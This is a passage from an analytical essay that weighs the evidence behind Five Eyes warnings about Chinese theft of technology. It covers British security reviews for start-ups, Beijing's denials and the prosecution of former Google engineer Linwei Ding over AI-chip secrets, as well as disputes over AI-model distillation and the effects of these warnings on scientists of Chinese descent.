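The British action plan is an online tool. A company answers a few questions and gets a free list of measures to take, according to the UK cyber security centre. Over 500 companies had created a plan by October 2024, which shows some interest but not how many carried out their plans.

Britain then began subsidising security reviews for small and medium-sized companies. The scheme opened on 10 July 2025 with up to 500 places, according to the UK government's *New backing for small businesses to protect their intellectual property*. The government pays £2,500 towards each review and the company pays £500. An expert reviewer visits the site, writes a report with recommendations and checks on progress six months later.

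Applications for the first round closed on 31 January 2026, according to Business Wales. A new round opened on 23 October 2026 and runs until 31 January 2027, with over 300 grants available. Innovate UK plans to continue the scheme to 2029 and support up to 1,000 organisations in total, but it does not say how many reviews have been completed. The renewal suggests that the government thinks the scheme is worthwhile, though it does not show that the first 500 places were filled.

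The clearest evidence that companies need this advice is NPSA's finding that 55 per cent of companies do no pre-employment screening. NPSA also found that 39 per cent have only one protective or cyber security measure in place. The government's announcement does not explain how many companies NPSA asked or how it chose them, so these figures may not represent start-ups in general. However, companies have little reason to exaggerate their own weaknesses.

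In the same announcement, security minister Dan Jarvis said that 98 per cent of businesses reported lacking the knowledge to identify security threats, but 98 per cent of participants in a 2023 pilot of the reviews said that they now had enough knowledge to do so. Only the second claim refers to a specific group, so the most likely explanation is that someone garbled the pilot result when drafting the minister's statement. Jarvis's figure should not be used without a separate source.

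Even the pilot result shows only that participants felt better informed, and they might still fail to recognise a disguised investor. The same share committed to further action, but committing is easy just after a review, and participants may find it hard to follow through. Business West's *New secure innovation service earns strong endorsement* reports similarly favourable comments from later participants but gives no figures.

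On the panel, McCallum cited a survey result about Trusted Research, an older British campaign that advises universities on the risks of international collaboration. He said that 84 per cent of the universities that had received the guidance had changed how they made decisions. This is better evidence than a count of downloads because it concerns behaviour, but he did not say how large the changes were or whether they had prevented any theft.

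The six-month follow-up visits could provide better evidence, since a reviewer can see whether a company has restricted access or started screening staff. But the scheme does not require companies to adopt the recommendations, and the £3,000 does not pay for them, so Innovate UK refuses to treat a review as a certification.

Each reviewed company gets a £300 voucher towards Cyber Essentials, a separate British certificate for basic computer security. In an answer published by Parallel Parliament (2025), a minister cited insurance data showing that certified organisations were 92 per cent less likely to make a cyber insurance claim. Some of that difference may arise because careful organisations are more likely to seek certification. Insurance claims are also a poor measure of espionage, which a victim may never notice.

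Outside Britain the follow-up has mostly been more advice. According to Vanguard (2025), the Canadian service and several American agencies warned start-ups in September 2025 about international pitch competitions, where companies present their technology to investors and may reveal too much. Lexpert's *CSIS guidance aims to keep Western tech startups safe* lists due diligence and data protection among the suggested precautions. Ministers from the five countries met in Sydney in August 2026. Their statement, *Five Country Ministerial 2026*, names harmful foreign investment as a threat but does not mention the Secure Innovation guidance.

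When the shared guidance came out, Sharwood doubted in The Register that "PDF checklists" would be enough to change start-ups that prize speed over caution. The British reviews partly address this doubt, because an expert who visits is harder to ignore than a booklet. To find out whether the reviews reduce theft, the government would have to compare reviewed companies with similar unreviewed ones. Even then, the results could be misleading, because companies with better security may detect more of the thefts they suffer.

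## The objections and the evidence: Beijing's denial, fears of profiling and the dispute over theft

Liu Pengyu, spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, told Reuters in the week of the summit that China was committed to protecting intellectual property and opposed "groundless allegations and smears". On 23 October 2023, the day after the *60 Minutes* broadcast, Mao Ning of China's Foreign Ministry also called the charges groundless. According to the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, she described the Five Eyes as "the world's biggest intelligence association" and said it habitually fabricated information about China. The Global Times and The Asia Business Daily's *China says it "cannot agree" with Five Eyes' criticism of 'technology theft'* both reported her saying that the United States eavesdropped on a huge scale, including on its own allies.

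Mao had a point about eavesdropping, which leaks by the American contractor Edward Snowden had exposed ten years earlier. But Burgess had already conceded that point, and he was objecting to the theft of technology for companies. Neither Mao nor Liu is reported to have addressed any of the chiefs' examples, including the Sinovel conviction.

In *The "Five Eyes" for the first time herald a new era*, published by the Asian American Legal Defense and Education Fund, the columnist Emil Guillermo objected that the broadcast "played like a warning to all Asian Americans". He did not deny that China steals or intimidates its critics abroad. But Wray wanted people in technology to be the FBI's eyes and ears, and Guillermo recalled that this approach had led to false accusations before. His main example was Wen Ho Lee, a nuclear scientist at Los Alamos who spent nine months in solitary confinement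 before prosecutors dropped 58 of the 59 charges against him in 2000.

Rangappa, the former FBI agent, thought the alarm was justified. She argued that China can use its whole state to support a hacking campaign, while the American government depends on each company to report attacks and defend itself. She also compared the FBI's 2,000 China investigations with its roughly 14,000 agents, only a fraction of whom work in counterintelligence. The comparison is good evidence that the bureau was stretched, but it doesn't show how much China had stolen.

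### Is it more than ordinary spying?

American agencies do spy on foreign companies, for example to find out who is supplying a weapons programme, but US policy forbids them to steal a foreign company's secrets to give an American competitor an advantage. According to ChinaTechNews' *The Case for Economic Espionage* (2026), the Nixon administration considered passing intelligence to Detroit's carmakers, but the president's advisory board rejected the idea as "inappropriate". Later, a case officer told the CIA's director, "I'm prepared to give my life for my country, but not for a company." President Barack Obama codified this long-standing rule in 2014.

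According to the same essay, the CIA told the Senate in 1996 that two friendly governments, France and Israel, were among those engaged in economic espionage, and news reports said that French intelligence had put microphones in the first-class seats of Air France jets. The young United States also paid bounties for technology stolen from Britain. Burgess was right that China does what American policy prohibits, but the practice is not new or unique to China.

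The American rule may not last either. The essay accepts that China steals on a large scale and concludes that the United States should do the same, under strict oversight, and give the results to its own technology companies. It also reports that in September 2026 the Trump administration disclosed that the CIA and other agencies had begun to broaden their spying on China, including Chinese industry. If Washington dropped the ban, American officials could no longer object in principle to theft for companies, only to theft from the United States.

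China has formally accepted the distinction that Burgess drew. In September 2015 Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage. The agreement did not restrict ordinary espionage. It covered only theft by computer, so bribing an engineer to copy files would not obviously break it. The security company FireEye found that Chinese intrusions had fallen sharply, starting in mid-2014, before the agreement. By November 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise.

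The claim about scale is harder to test. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counted 224 reported incidents of Chinese espionage against the United States from 2000 to 2023, more than half of them aimed at commercial technology. *Five Eyes security alliance warn of ‘unprecedented’ Chinese spying* (Moon, 2023) reports that 69 per cent of the incidents came to light after Xi took office, or about 15 a year, up from five or six a year before. Some of the increase is probably real, but the FBI was also looking harder and companies had become more willing to talk about Chinese hacking.

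At first sight 224 incidents in more than two decades are difficult to square with 2,000 FBI investigations open at the same time. They measure different things:

- An investigation does not prove theft, and several may concern one scheme.
- An incident enters the think tank's count only if it becomes public. One incident can be a single employee with a USB stick or a hacking campaign against dozens of companies, and thefts that nobody noticed or reported are missing.
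- A conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt and usually a defendant within reach of an American court. Hackers who stay in China almost never stand trial, so convictions understate the problem, perhaps by a lot.

The Pangang case shows how difficult it can be to convict a state-owned company of stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors alleged that Pangang, a Chinese state-owned group, paid a California engineer, Walter Liew, to obtain DuPont's secret process for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment. A jury convicted Liew in 2014, and he received 15 years in prison. The case against Pangang was the first under the Economic Espionage Act against a company owned by the Chinese government. According to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, it came to trial on 7 July 2026, and the Justice Department abandoned it six days later without giving a reason. Prosecutors cannot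 bring the charges again. The DuPont theft still belongs in a count of incidents, even though no state company was convicted of it.

These figures are not enough to test Burgess's claim that the theft is "unprecedented in human history". That would require applying the same counting rules to other countries and earlier periods, including the Soviet Union's long campaign for Western technology. The damage is also poorly known. In 2021 the acting head of the US counterintelligence center put the annual loss at between $200 billion and $600 billion. Burgess may well be right, since China's economy and its reach into foreign networks are far larger than the Soviet Union's were. But outsiders can't check unless the governments release their damage assessments and the methods behind them.

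### Has anyone stolen AI?

When Wray said on stage that the Chinese were keen to steal American AI, Linwei Ding, an engineer still working at Google, had already copied a large part of the company's plans for AI supercomputers.

Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in 2019. From spring 2022 he copied text from internal documents into the notes application on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* gives the total as 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. The documents described Google's custom AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Meanwhile a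 Chinese company, Rongshu, offered him a job as chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, and applied to a Chinese government-sponsored talent programme. He downloaded the files to his own computer that December, shortly before leaving Google.

American law has two offences for this kind of conduct. Theft of trade secrets carries up to ten years in prison per count. Economic espionage carries up to 15, but prosecutors must also prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. Ding argued before the trial that no government had sponsored him. According to Courthouse News, Judge Vince Chhabria replied that the law did not require sponsorship.

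At the trial in January 2026 the defence argued that Google had been careless with the material. *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (Poritz, 2026) reported that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents at issue, and that some of the information was already in patents. The jury took three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts, seven of each offence, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The think tank FDD celebrated the verdict in *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026).

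On 20 August 2026 Judge Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven counts of economic espionage but let the seven theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The espionage counts failed because Ding had finished uploading the files by the spring of 2023, while the evidence that he hoped to work with Chinese state bodies dated from that autumn. The judge wrote that even this evidence "merely suggested" that Ding wanted "to make money off the Chinese government". MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) also quotes the judge's finding that nothing at the trial indicated that any of Ding's colleagues in China had government ties.

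On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less one day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Ding has appealed against his conviction. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four Chinese investment entities. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) reports that MiraclePlus, a Beijing venture capital firm, had given Zhisuan its seed funding, and that Ding had promoted his company's ability to copy Google's technology for use in China. China's commerce ministry said it "firmly opposes" the sanctions, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The sanctions law targets significant theft of trade secrets, so the State Department did not have to prove the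 part of the case that prosecutors had been unable to prove.

An employee did steal AI secrets from a leading American company and start a business in China, much as the chiefs had warned. He took plans for the machines that train AI models, not a finished model. The court did not find that he stole them for the Chinese state. To prove that in a future case, prosecutors would need messages, payments or instructions connecting the thief with Chinese officials before or during the theft. Prosecutors usually rely on such evidence, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

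By the time Ding was sentenced, US officials were more worried about distillation, the training of one model on a stronger model's answers, which does not require a thief inside the company. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation.

Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the Americans in July. Developers do routinely use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models, and it is not in itself illegal. But OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' answers to build competing models, so a company that does so is breaking its contract, and may also be deceiving the developer if it hides its identity.

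Distillation is still different from what Ding did. A trade secret has to be secret, and developers sell their models' answers. Distillation uses those answers to copy some of a model's abilities, which reduces the developer's lead. It doesn't reveal the model's weights, its code or the design of the computers that trained it. Calling distillation "theft" is therefore a legal argument as well as a description, and a court ruling on a clear case would help settle it.

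People close to the matter also disagree about how much China has gained. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The American companies could publish account records showing how many answers each Chinese developer collected, but the effect on the Chinese models is harder to establish. The best test would be to train the same model with and without those answers, and only the Chinese developers can do that with their own systems.

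### Can the warnings spare Chinese scientists?

The chiefs tried to distinguish the Chinese government from people of Chinese descent. On television Wray said, "We welcome business with China, visitors from China and academic exchange." In a 2020 speech he had said that the threat was not about the Chinese people, and certainly not about Chinese Americans. At Stanford, Vigneault said he wanted universities to keep attracting talent from everywhere, "including from China", according to the Hoover Institution transcript.

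But in the same answer Vigneault exaggerated the reach of Chinese law over people of Chinese origin abroad. An employer who believed him would have a reason to distrust an employee whose family left China three generations ago. Such distrust would be unfair, and it would also be poor security. Rangappa points out that China no longer recruits only ethnic Chinese, and names three Americans from the CIA, the State Department and military intelligence as examples.

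Critics could also point to recent prosecutions. The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in 2018 to pursue economic espionage, but many of its cases against academics concerned undeclared links to Chinese institutions, not stolen secrets. Anming Hu, an engineering professor in Tennessee, stood trial for allegedly hiding such a link from NASA. A judge acquitted him of every charge in September 2021. *Prof. Anming Hu Acquitted* (LexisNexis, 2021) reproduces the order.

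Guo, Aloe and Hao (2021) compiled a database of 77 cases for *The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess*, published in MIT Technology Review. Only about a quarter of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, and about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted. Nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. The low conviction rate partly reflects cases that were still pending and defendants who were out of reach in China. A programme about China was also always likely to charge many Chinese people. The small share of espionage cases is stronger evidence against the programme, because espionage was the reason for it.

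The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official who reviewed it, did not conclude that prosecutors had acted out of bias, but he accepted that the name had fed a harmful perception that they applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. Suspicion of bias continued after the programme ended. Law360's *USA v. Ding* reports that in April 2025 Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the Ding case if it had involved another country. He later rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury.

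The best-known survey of the effects, reported in *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie et al., 2023), received answers from 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had received federal grants, 45 per cent now avoided applying for them. Xie and colleagues also used the addresses on published papers to follow scientists' careers, and found a steady increase in moves from the United States to China.

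These numbers are high, but they may overstate the true shares because frightened scientists may have been more likely to answer. China was also offering returning scientists good salaries and laboratories, which would have attracted some of them anyway. The survey took place more than a year before the summit, so it cannot be used to measure the effect of the chiefs' own warnings. A repeat survey of a random sample, with scientists of Indian or European origin in the same fields for comparison, would be much more informative.

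Australians were having a similar argument in 2026. Collinson (2026) describes a University of Technology Sydney webinar that June in which Wanning Sun, a professor at the university, presented unpublished interviews with senior scientists of Chinese background. The scientists accepted that sensitive research needs protection but complained of "over-securitisation". They said officials were treating more and more research as having military uses, and universities were discouraging grant applications, joint papers and visits that involved China. Some Chinese PhD applicants had waited 18 months for a visa. Sun said that scientists were leaving for China "at all levels", but the panel had no figures on how many. The organisers could not find a Chinese-background researcher in science or engineering who would join the panel.

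Nobody there dismissed the security concerns, and Collinson cites Burgess's case of the visiting professor. But cutting research ties would harm Australia far more than China. Over the previous five years, 54 per cent of Australia's most-cited papers in computer science, materials science and engineering had a Chinese co-author, while only 5 per cent of China's had an Australian one. It would also harm AI research in Australia. Of the top AI researchers who completed PhDs there, 57 per cent had come from Chinese undergraduate programmes and 13 per cent from Australian ones.

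The co-authorship figures measure what Australia gains from working with China, but not what it loses to espionage. ASIO could publish the number of research projects it has found compromised, without naming them, and universities could record how many scientists leave and why. Australia could then compare the harm its restrictions prevent with the harm they cause.
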